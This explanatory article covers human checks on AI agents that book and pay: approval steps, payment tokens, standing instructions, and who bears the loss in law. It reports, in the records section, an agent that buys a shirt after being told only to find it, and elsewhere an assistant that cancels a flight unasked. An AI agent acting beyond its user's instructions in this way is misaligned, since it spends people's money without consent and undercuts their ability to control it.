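# Human checking of AI agents' actions: liability, error rates and the time it costs

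## What it means for a person to check an AI agent's work

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps and can take actions such as filling in a form, sending a message, booking a room or paying a bill. In a human check, a person examines an agent's action or output and can stop or correct it. That person may be the customer the agent acts for or an employee of the deployer, the business that uses the agent. The provider is the company that makes or supplies the agent. Human checks are the usual safeguard against an agent's mistakes, but they take time, and saving time is a major reason people use agents.

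### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a basic chatbot as limited to a single output per query, whereas an agent carries out many steps without direct human involvement. Someone who asks a chatbot about hotels in Naples gets a list, then opens a hotel's website, picks the dates, reads the address and types in a card number. They do a good deal of checking along the way without thinking of it as checking, and this incidental checking disappears when an agent takes over those steps.

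Products of this kind are already on sale. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer. ChatGPT uses it to read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, and can carry on after the user has closed their laptop. Some of the company's agents can now also pay for things through the wallet announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

*AI Concierge Services*, a blog post by the law firm Morgan Lewis about contracts for such services, opens with an invented case. A traveller asks an AI concierge, an agent that arranges trips, to book a quiet oceanfront hotel in Naples for the weekend. The agent books a nonrefundable hotel in Naples, Florida, and a flight to Rome. The traveller finds out only when the confirmations arrive. Real agents have made mistakes of similar size. An assistant called Instinct cancelled a user's flight in the middle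 of a query and ran up a $200 no-show fee at a restaurant, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026).

The hotel booking in the Naples case looks fine on its own. The hotel exists, it is by the sea, and it is in a town called Naples. The word "oceanfront" may even have led the agent to choose the Naples in Florida. The mistake shows only when someone compares the booking with the flight or with what the traveller wanted.

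A chatbot could have left the ambiguity unresolved, since a list with hotels from both cities does no harm, but an agent has to resolve it before booking. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, reports the same point from Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of the travel-technology company Travelport: a vague request for a trip to New York still has to end in an itinerary precise enough to book. So the agent fills in what the user left out, which can be a lot. The request "Handle my travel", an example in the research review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), doesn't specify how much the agent may spend, which airports are acceptable, whether it may buy something nonrefundable or who may see the traveller's identity documents.

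The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that a mistake in one step can carry over into later steps and grow. If the concierge had gone on to book a hire car and a dinner table after its wrong guess, it would probably have booked them in Florida too.

### Before, during or after

Whether a person could have saved the weekend depends mostly on when that person looks.

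An approval step is a human check made before the action takes effect. The agent finds the hotel, pauses and asks. For nonrefundable bookings, Morgan Lewis suggests that the traveller should have to confirm the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms before the purchase goes through. The Naples mistake is cheapest to catch at this point, because no money has moved. The traveller types "Italy" and the agent searches again. But the traveller can catch the mistake only if the screen shows it. Almost anybody would approve "Hotel in Naples, two nights, nonrefundable", which leaves out the country. Approving the plan in advance doesn't help much either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one step. A traveller could approve the plan "book a hotel in Naples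 for the weekend" without knowing which Naples the agent would choose.

Supervision happens while the agent works. The traveller follows its progress and steps in when something looks wrong, such as a map of the Gulf coast. OpenAI tells users of its cloud browser to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information, and lets them take over the controls. A supervisor sees context that a confirmation screen leaves out, but has to watch the whole task, and nearly all of that time is spent on steps that are going well. Few people will do this for an agent whose selling point is that it keeps working after they leave. Supervision is also difficult because, as IMDA notes, agents make decisions so fast that people struggle to detect and prevent a bad action before it does harm.

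Review happens after the action. In the Naples case, the traveller reviews the confirmations and finds the mistake, but the money is already gone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on agents that run with little supervision, says a human in the loop is not a meaningful control if the person arrives after the consequential change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* likewise classes a question asked after an irreversible act as notification rather than control.

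Reviewing the booking after the agent has made it can still help the Naples traveller a little. Someone who reads the confirmation on Tuesday has a few days to find a room in Italy at an ordinary price and to plead with the hotel in Florida. Someone who first reads it at the airport in Rome has neither option. If the hotel had offered free cancellation, review would have worked about as well as approval, without delaying the agent. The case for asking first is strongest when nobody can undo the action, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation prompts in those cases.

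A single product can combine all of these. The cloud browser prompts the user to confirm before it makes a booking or payment, the user can follow the task and interrupt it, and OpenAI advises checking the result before relying on it.

Researchers often count what people do before the agent starts as a form of oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review a teaching chatbot's answers, distinguishes "anticipatory" oversight, in which people define what the system may do, from real-time monitoring and periodic review. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found that they set controls in advance and planned with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its output.

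One such measure is the standing instruction, which gives the agent permission in advance, within stated limits, so it doesn't have to ask each time. An example is "Book what you like under $300 a night, refundable rates only." Nobody examines the individual bookings made under a standing instruction, so it does not count as a human check, but it affects how many checks the agent has to ask for. In the Naples case, it would not have stopped the mistake but would have kept its cost low.

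### Why someone should check, and why nobody can check everything

The argument for checking starts from responsibility, because when an agent books the wrong hotel, somebody has to bear the loss and software can't. In *AI can plan your dream event*, an opinion piece about weddings and holidays, Konsel-Taylor (2026) asks who answers for the damage when a booking falls apart, and wants "a human emergency brake" wherever money and meaningful experiences are at stake. IMDA states that humans must remain accountable. If a person is going to answer for an agent's mistakes, it seems fair and prudent to give that person a chance to stop them.

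There is a gap in this argument, though. People can answer for things they never looked at, as a restaurant owner does for a dish that makes a customer ill. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, hold that whoever sets an agent to work is morally answerable for what it does regardless of fault, because that person had the opportunity to take precautions beforehand. They make this argument for agents whose separate actions nobody reviews one by one. Responsibility, then, is a reason to have some safeguard, and a human check before each action is only one candidate. (Who bears the loss in law is a further question.)

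The argument against checking every action is that it takes too much time. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts her messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she reviews each action as it happens, she is again making the decisions one at a time and loses the efficiency she wanted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for humans to approve each action as agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions. IMDA insists on accountability but also concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

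More checking does not always make an agent's work safer. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on designing software around agents, warns that reviewers do worse work when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were experienced users with good reason to care about mistakes, yet they did not check everything. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by taking passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. This finding applies only in part to travel bookings, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at one large technology company and a traveller has no test suite to run on a hotel booking.

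The two arguments can conflict within one product. Morgan Lewis warns about concierge services that advertise hands-free booking while their terms require the traveller to confirm every detail independently. The agent is rather little help if the traveller follows those terms, but travellers who trust the advertising don't check anything.

IMDA sets out a range of arrangements, from a person approving every action, through approval at significant steps or only at critical ones, to a person who observes and perhaps audits afterwards. Most real arrangements fall between these extremes, and where they fall greatly affects how much time checking takes. The Naples concierge might take thirty steps to book a hotel, most of them searches and page loads that don't commit anyone to anything. It would be absurd for a person to approve all thirty, but approving only the payment might take half a minute.

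### Five quantities

Whether that half-minute is well spent depends on five things.

- The *error rate* is the share of completed actions that are wrong before anyone checks them. Wrong means wrong for the person who asked: the Florida booking counts as an error although the hotel's system recorded it as a success.
- The *catch rate* is the share of wrong actions that a human check finds.
- *Checking time* is the number of minutes a person spends on one check. The person spends them whether or not anything is wrong.
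- *Repair cost* is what it costs to put right an error that the check has found. With an approval step in the Naples case, this is one more hotel search.
- *Missed-error cost* is what an error costs, to anyone, if nobody finds it in time. Here it includes the nonrefundable room and a replacement in Italy, which in Morgan Lewis' illustration may cost three times as much at the last minute, and perhaps change fees and ground transport.

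In the last definition, "in time" means that the Naples mistake counts as a missed-error cost even though the traveller noticed it, because the money had already gone. "To anyone" means that a refund does not remove the cost, because if the booking platform reimburses the traveller, the platform loses the money instead.

Whether an agent's work is worth checking depends on how much harm an error would do and how long checking takes, as well as on the error rate, though people deciding whether to trust an agent tend to ask only how accurate it is. Suppose an agent gets one booking in fifty wrong, and checking a booking takes a minute. If it reserves restaurant tables that are easy to cancel, and a wrong table takes five minutes to sort out, then fifty minutes of checking prevent at most five minutes of trouble. If it books nonrefundable hotels with the same error rate, those fifty minutes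 may prevent a ruined weekend and the loss of several hundred dollars.

Now suppose the traveller does check the hotels, but so carelessly that they catch only one wrong booking in five. The checking still takes fifty minutes. Mitchell and colleagues stress that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and they give two reasons that apply directly to approval screens. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and their attention declines when they have to approve many actions, nearly all of them sound (approval fatigue). In that case, a confirmation that shows "Florida, USA" next to "flight to Rome" might help more than a more accurate agent.

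Some organisations already consider more than how often an agent errs. According to IMDA, before the automation company Dayos let an agent handle its internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that evaluations of oversight measure detection, time and recovery, among other things, and not just whether an approval button exists.

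If the other four quantities stay fixed, the break-even error rate is the rate below which a check costs more than it saves. In practice, the quantities tend to change together. A quicker check will usually catch fewer errors, and a better agent can make its checker worse. Mitchell and colleagues revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. For example, a traveller whose agent has booked forty good hotels in a row is unlikely to read the next confirmation closely.

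## How approval steps work when an agent books or pays

An approval step makes sense at payment, because that is usually when a mistake starts to cost money. OpenAI included one in ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet is open to adults in the US who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and hold an eligible card, and it works through dots, OpenAI's personal agents. OpenAI calls it the first wallet that both lets agents pay without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase.

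### One purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

Suppose a subscriber asks her dot to buy noise-cancelling headphones for under $150, to arrive before she flies on Friday. She has already added a card to the wallet, a one-time step. The dot searches, compares options, picks a pair and prepares the order, but it needs her approval to place it.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes how a user approves an agent's purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card to be charged, then approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This creates a record of the purchase the user authorised the agent to make. The payment network then supplies a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date. The shop uses the token to charge the user's real card, and neither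 the shop nor the agent receives the real card number.

The network issues the token only after the approval, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. A dot that skips the question in the wallet therefore has no token to pay with, whereas an agent that merely has an instruction to ask before paying might pay without asking.

This protection covers only payments made through the wallet. Many people save a card in their account at a shop, and an agent signed in to that account might be able to place an order without using the wallet.

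Tokens mainly protect against theft. In Instant Checkout, a shopping feature that OpenAI launched in 2025 and has since retired, each token worked only for a specific merchant and amount, according to VentureBeat. A thief could do little with such a token, but it would not stop an agent from buying the wrong headphones from that merchant.

Her approval also doesn't guarantee that she gets the headphones. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that a shop's website may block the agent by accident, and that its fraud system may mistake a legitimate purchase for a suspicious one and decline or cancel it. OpenAI is asking shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, so that they can tell a customer's agent from an unwanted one. Until they do, some users will spend time checking purchases that then fail.

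### What the approval proves

A wallet record of a purchase approved by face or fingerprint is good evidence that the user agreed to that purchase at that total. A button click is weaker evidence because it could have come from anyone holding the phone, or from the agent itself. If the screen showed a price of $140 for headphones and the user approved it with her fingerprint, she will struggle to argue later that she never agreed to spend that much.

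A face scan is much weaker evidence that a user wanted a particular purchase than that she authorized the payment. The wallet records what she allowed the agent to buy, which may differ from what she first asked for. If the agent picks headphones without the noise cancelling she requested, or a pair that ships too late, the total is still correct and the scan still matches her face. The scan also doesn't show that she read the screen, since it takes the same time whether she did or not.

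OpenAI's description of the review lists the items, the total and the card, but not the delivery date, the return terms or the user's original request. A given order may well display some of these, but a user who wants to compare the order with her request has to do it from memory. That's easy for headphones ordered two minutes ago, but harder if the dot has been working since the morning and comes back with a question while she is in a meeting.

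### Europe's older rule

European law required a human step in many payments before shopping agents existed. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, calls this step strong customer authentication. It applies when a customer logs in to a payment account online or starts an electronic payment. The detailed rules have applied since September 2019. The bank or other payment provider must verify at least two independent factors from three categories: something only the customer knows (such as a password), something only the customer has (such as a phone), and something the customer is (such as a fingerprint).

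For online payments, the rules also require dynamic linking. The customer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication produces a code that works only for that amount and that payee. If an agent showed its user a price of €140 and then tried to pay €190, or to pay a different shop, the code would fail.

The link covers the price and the payee, but not the goods. If both match what the customer saw, the payment passes whether the room is in Florida or Italy. This made sense for a rule meant to stop strangers from spending someone else's money. A customer who approved an online payment in 2019 had normally just chosen the goods, so the bank had no reason to ask about them. With an agent, the person who approves the payment may never have seen the product page.

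The rule also has a good many exemptions, and they are of some interest here because they let payments through without any human step. Providers may skip authentication for:

- online payments of up to €30, until these add up to €100 or there have been five in a row since the customer last authenticated;
- repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, after the first;
- payees that the customer has placed on a trusted list with the bank;
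- online payments that the provider's risk analysis rates as low-risk, with a ceiling that depends on the provider's fraud record.

For card payments, that last ceiling is €100 if fraud makes up no more than 0.13% of the provider's online card payments by value, and €500 if it makes up no more than 0.01%. Providers can still require authentication when an exemption is available. Payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, such as a phone bill that varies from month to month, are also outside the requirement, though a customer who sets up the agreement online generally has to authenticate then.

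In Europe, an agent may be able to buy a €12 cable without asking the customer to approve the payment, but a €900 flight will usually require approval on the customer's phone. The exemptions depend on price, payee and fraud risk, not on how likely the agent is to have misunderstood the request, which a bank would have no obvious way to find out. EU legislators agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace the directive, and it keeps strong customer authentication.

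### Permission in advance

OpenAI expects to stop asking for a face scan at every purchase. Users will eventually be able to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", according to a company statement that Steele (2026) quotes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. They would set spending limits, purchase categories or time periods and approve in advance any purchase that falls within them. Biometric checks and records of authorisation would remain, but a standing instruction would replace the approval of each purchase.

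Visa and OpenAI had already outlined such controls in June 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* lists spending caps, approval thresholds, merchant restrictions and card credentials that belong to one agent. Suppose the headphone buyer sets a cap of $500 a month, an approval threshold of $100 and a list of six shops. Her agent can buy a $40 cable from any of the six without asking. The $140 headphones are within the cap but over the threshold, so the agent has to ask. It can't buy from any other shop.

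Only the threshold brings in a person. The cap and the list of shops only limit how much the agent can spend and where. An agent could buy the wrong cable every week and stay comfortably inside all three limits. (Where to put the threshold is a problem of its own.)

When the companies announced the arrangement, they gave no launch date, and Visa's product page warned that the final version "may not contain all of the features described". Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* adds that neither company knew exactly what users would see. It also reports more ambitious uses, such as paying business invoices, or letting OpenAI's coding agents buy computing power and software services on their own within set limits. If a coding agent needs more computing power at three in the morning, a standing instruction is much more suitable than an approval step, which would mean waking somebody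 up or waiting.

Simpler controls have also reached consumers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that PayBox, a wallet for agents from the payments company MoonPay, lets users restrict an agent to purchases under, say, $100 or require a notice before every purchase.

Visa expects people to move gradually from approving each purchase to letting the agent buy without asking. Its chief product and strategy officer, Jack Forestell, acknowledged that trust will take time, and the company expects agents to ask the consumer to approve most purchases at first, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). The Next Web reports that Forestell described a later stage in which a user has approved a thousand purchases and the agent then offers to "just not check".

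A thousand sound purchases would be evidence mainly of how an agent handles similar purchases. If nine hundred were paper towels and coffee, the user could infer very little from them about how the agent would handle a nonrefundable flight. The user can also count purchases as sound only if they would have noticed a bad one.

### Signed authorisations

If the user isn't there when the agent pays, the shop and the bank need another way to know that the user gave permission. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of technical rules that is meant to provide one. It lets agents, shops and payment companies pass cryptographically signed authorisations to one another, and anyone who holds the record can verify who signed it and whether it has changed since.

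The version Google published in September 2025 calls these authorisations mandates and treats purchases differently depending on whether the user is present. When she is, the shop fixes the contents and price of the cart, and she signs that exact cart on her own device. This approval step is much like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, but the shop also commits to the price.

If the user won't be present for a purchase, she signs a statement of intent beforehand. It describes what she wants, how she is willing to pay and when the permission expires, and it includes the agent's restatement of her request in ordinary language. The agent completes the purchase by itself once the conditions are met. Google's example is an agent that buys concert tickets the moment they go on sale, when waiting for approval could easily mean missing them. A shop that isn't sure its goods fit the description can require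 the user to come back and confirm. Every purchase also has a separate payment mandate, which shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

The restatement lets the user catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts. If the concierge had written "a quiet hotel by the sea in Naples, Florida" and asked the traveller to sign, the traveller might have caught the error. A restatement with only "Naples" in it would have hidden the error, and the traveller would have signed it.

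Machines can enforce only some of what a user's signed statement asks for. A price limit or an expiry date is simple to test at the checkout, but "quiet" or "something my mother would like" is not. The statement records these requests, which may help the user afterwards, but nobody checks the purchase against them before payment.

### When the records don't meet

Even complete records can fail to show what the user authorised. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, August), gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the customer's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge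 to the instruction.

Approval steps can fail partly because permission to use an account tends to be broad and long-lived. Many services rely on OAuth, a standard way to let one application act in another without handing over the password. The application receives an access token, which the user may have approved weeks ago and which may cover purchases generally. If the user tells the agent today not to buy, that instruction stays inside the agent provider's system, so the retailer sees only a valid token and completes the sale.

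Forestell raised a similar worry with Fortune. The consumer's intent and the merchant's processing could both be in order, yet "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". For this reason, Visa is changing its tokens and the data it captures with agent purchases.

Luitel proposes keeping the evidence with the purchase. The provider would turn the user's request into limits that other companies' systems can apply. In this case, the agent could search for fifteen minutes but could not buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts. The provider would then sign a record linking the account, the agent and the limits to a reference for this one task, and every company involved would store that reference. At the checkout, the retailer would check the proposed purchase against the signed limits and refuse any sale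 that broke them. Each company would keep its records in a form that reveals tampering.

AP2 can provide evidence of the limits the user approved and what each participant saw. Luitel points out that it doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence, or how to retrieve it later.

Persuading retailers to join may be harder. Under the scheme, a shop would have to refuse a valid payment because of an instruction its customer gave to another company. A shop that expects expensive disputes might welcome that, but one that sells $30 shirts and rarely gets complaints has less reason to rebuild its checkout.

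Legislation could supply a reason, and a bill in the US Senate would partly do so. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. It defines a "custodial user agent" as one with authority to act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable manner, and would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. As Luitel reads it, the bill would not expressly require the chain of evidence across separate companies that the shirt buyer lacks. NIST's work on agent identity, which it set out in a draft paper in February 2026, starts with agents that operate inside organisations and leaves consumer agents for later.

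An approval step makes it easier to settle a dispute over a purchase, such as a shirt the customer denies authorizing. If every purchase needs a face scan and the provider has no record of an approval for the shirt, that supports the customer's account. These disputes become harder to settle as people switch to standing instructions, because purchases without individual approval are then normal and somebody has to work out whether the shirt fell within the permission.

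### A seller that won't take the user's word

All of these arrangements depend on sellers accepting orders that agents place with the user's approval. On 11 November 2026, two days before OpenAI launched its wallet, United Airlines said it would prohibit unauthorised personal agents from using its digital platforms and would also restrict them through travel agencies and fare-comparison sites. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reported the decision as a ban on booking by agents, on the grounds of security and possible breaches of federal rules.

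*United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives United Airlines' reasons for the restriction. Customers who share their login with an agent may expose sensitive information. The agent may make unintended purchases, change the account or spend the customer's frequent-flyer miles. Automated actions could also violate aviation and transport regulations. United gives the example of check-in, where a human has to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

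An approval step like OpenAI's should reduce unintended card purchases, but it solves only part of the problem. A wallet that hides the card number doesn't restrict an agent that has the password to the whole account. Miles don't pass through a card network, so an agent could spend them without triggering any check in the wallet. Approving a fare in March also doesn't confirm what a traveller will pack in June, so an agent could tick the box about her bags without any information about what is in them.

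The check-in argument is United's strongest reason but also its narrowest, because it only justifies making passengers check in for themselves. To explain why an agent shouldn't book the seat, United has to rely on the risks to accounts and the unintended purchases.

United may also have a commercial reason for the ban. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that chief executive Scott Kirby has spoken of avoiding a new intermediary between the airline and its customers, and that United has reserved the right to cancel bookings that break the ban. United's announcement mentions neither point. If Kirby's concern is a major reason for the ban, better proof of the user's approval won't persuade United to lift it, because United isn't really disputing that the customer agreed.

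Amazon also stops agents from buying on its site, and the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them, according to Constantin. A traveller who wants a United flight still has to pick the dates, read the itinerary and enter the details herself. She does all the incidental checking that an agent would have removed, but saves no time.

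## Who bears the loss when an agent books or buys the wrong thing

Suppose the Naples traveller never set up an approval step, and the concierge booked the hotel in Florida without asking. The hotel has charged a nonrefundable $600 to the traveller's credit card. A loss stays with the person who suffers it unless they can show that someone else has a duty to compensate them. Since the hotel already has its money, the traveller is the one who has to show this.

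When an AI concierge makes the wrong hotel booking, the loss could fall on the hotel, the booking platform, the company that provides the concierge or the card issuer. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects most of them to have a plausible excuse: the hotel can blame outdated information from the platform, the platform can blame the AI vendor, and the vendor can blame an ambiguous request. Whoever bears the loss from a missed error has a reason to prevent the next one.

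### Why the software can't be liable

The concierge made the mistake, but nobody can recover $600 from it, because a program has no legal personality and no money. Courts can order only people and organisations to pay damages. The law therefore treats what a program does as the act of a person or business that uses it.

American law attributed a computer program's acts to the person using it long before AI agents could make bookings. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, has been adopted by the District of Columbia and every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act. The official comment includes the acts of an "electronic agent", which it describes as the person's tool. In the comment's example, a purchase order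 is the person's whether they type it themselves, an employee types it with their authority, or a computer issues it automatically when stock runs low.

Section 14 rules out the argument that a deal between two programs is not a contract because nobody intended it. The Massachusetts version, the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and applies the same principle to a deal between a program and a human. According to the official comment, the intention that a contract normally requires comes from programming and using the machine. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar effect, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

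So the traveller can't get out of the Florida booking merely because no human looked at it. Such a booking isn't always final, though, because section 14 leaves the terms of the contract and the effect of most mistakes to ordinary contract law. A separate rule in section 10 covers some errors that a person had no chance to correct.

It also fits a stock-ordering program better than a concierge. If a program orders 500 bolts whenever fewer than 100 remain, somebody chose both numbers, but no person chose Florida. The traveller chose to use a machine that fills in gaps, and a court may well decide that this is enough. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, an article by lawyers who advise on payments, notes that courts have yet to apply the common law of agency (the rules on when one person can act for another) to autonomous AI systems.

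### The position in English law

English law has no close equivalent of section 14, but English courts have long accepted contracts made through machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the Court of Appeal found that a motorist had made a contract with a car park by driving up to its automatic ticket machine, though no employee took part.

*You're Only Liable Twice*, a 2025 article on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, predicts that courts will apply existing legal concepts to AI agents, including agency. Most contracts can be made electronically, so an AI agent will usually have the technical means to make one and, depending on its instructions, the power to bind the person or business it acts for. If the agent goes beyond its instructions, a business may still be bound under apparent authority if it led outsiders to believe the agent could act for it. The article warns that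 apparent authority can be hard to disprove.

Another possibility is vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for wrongs its employees commit at work. English courts already extend it to relationships "akin to employment", so they might treat an AI agent like an employee of the business that deploys it. But vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone other than the employer, and it is unclear whether software can commit one. Technology's Legal Edge leaves open whether an agent has enough legal personality to owe anyone a duty of care. It would be simpler to sue the business for its own carelessness in overseeing the agent.

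Whoever sues must also prove that the breach caused the loss, which can be difficult if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. The EU proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants by presuming causation in some cases, but then scrapped it. Causation is easier to show in the Naples case, because the agent clearly booked Florida and the traveller lost $600 as a result. It is harder to show when the deployer tries to recover the loss from the company that built the model, and the two disagree over whether the model, the deployer's settings or the traveller's request was at fault.

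### When the business supplies the agent

A customer's position is strongest when the seller also supplies the software. The best-known case involves a chatbot that gave bad information, not an agent that made a bad booking.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares, and according to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the chatbot's answer linked to another page of the site, where the policy excluded requests made after travel.

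Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 that day, and a return ticket for C$845.38 on 16 November. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for it on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and then spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, after seeing a screenshot of the chat, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still wouldn't refund the difference. Moffatt took a claim for $880 to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

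In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure, and it relied on contract terms in its tariff. It also argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

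Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. The defence based on the tariff failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms.

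The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (Rivers seems to have made two slips of ten dollars each in the airline's favour, one in adding up what Moffatt had paid and one in working out the reduced fare to Toronto. Without them, the figures in his decision give damages of $670.88.)

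The decision is a weak precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care but barely discussed what reasonable care would have involved, and an airline that filed its tariff might do better. Still, few courts seem likely to let a business disown information its own system gives customers. Regulators take a similar view. Morgan Lewis cites the US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 statement that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", and the business site TechRound reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority holds that consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision.

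If the Naples concierge belonged to a chain with hotels in both cities, and the traveller had typed "Naples, Italy", the chain would be in much the same position as Air Canada. If the traveller had typed only "Naples" and the chain's confirmation correctly showed Florida, the chain could reply that it never made a false statement. The traveller would then have to argue that the chain was careless to let its concierge guess.

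### When the customer sends the agent

Now suppose the traveller uses a personal agent from a company unconnected with the hotel. The hotel made no misleading statement. It received an ordinary booking for an available room at the correct price, and has since turned other guests away.

To hold the traveller to the contract, the hotel has to show that the agent had authority to make it. Davis Wright Tremaine distinguishes express authority, such as an instruction to buy two concert tickets for Saturday at up to $400 each, from implied authority, which leaves the agent some discretion, such as an instruction to place the regular grocery order every Sunday. "Book a hotel in Naples" leaves a lot of discretion, and a hotel in Naples, Florida, arguably falls within it. If the instruction had said "Naples, Italy", the Florida booking would clearly be outside the agent's actual authority, but the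 hotel could still argue apparent authority, because the traveller gave the agent a name, an account and a means of payment. It is unsettled how much authority those things convey to a stranger.

A hotel can claim personally against a human travel agent who books without authority, but not against software. If a court releases the traveller from a booking made by software, the hotel has to pursue the software's provider or absorb the loss. That may make courts more reluctant to release the traveller.

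The traveller's other argument is mistake. Under section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a person who alone was mistaken may be able to get out of a contract if:

- the mistake concerned a basic assumption on which they made it;
- it had a material effect on the exchange, to their disadvantage;
- they do not bear the risk of the mistake; and
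- the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, apply this test to an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who needs to be at a conference in Paris, Texas. The customer's assumption about the city was basic, and the error hurts her. But she may well bear the risk. The provider's terms may put it on her, and one could argue that everybody knows agents make such mistakes and that anyone who uses one accepts them. A French hotel would also normally have no reason to suspect a mistake. Stern and Greenwood suggest that it might if the agent had left a note with the reservation saying the guest was coming for a conference in Paris, Texas.

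The same requirement would probably leave the Naples traveller bound by the booking, because plenty of people want a quiet room by the sea in Florida. Oddly, this means a user is more likely to be stuck with an agent's mistake the more plausible it looks to the seller. Stern and Greenwood mention an agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. A shop might well have reason to question an order like that from an ordinary customer, so the customer has some chance of getting out of the purchase.

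Many concierges fall between these two situations. A traveller may find one in an airline's app, on a travel agency's website or in a credit card portal, while other companies develop the software, run it and process the payment. The terms may describe the concierge as a tool that acts for nobody. Morgan Lewis considers such labels relevant but not decisive, because a court may also look at how the service works, what its operator told the customer and how the booking was confirmed. If the provider is legally the customer's agent, it also owes her fiduciary duties, such as loyalty.

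### What the card issuer will refund

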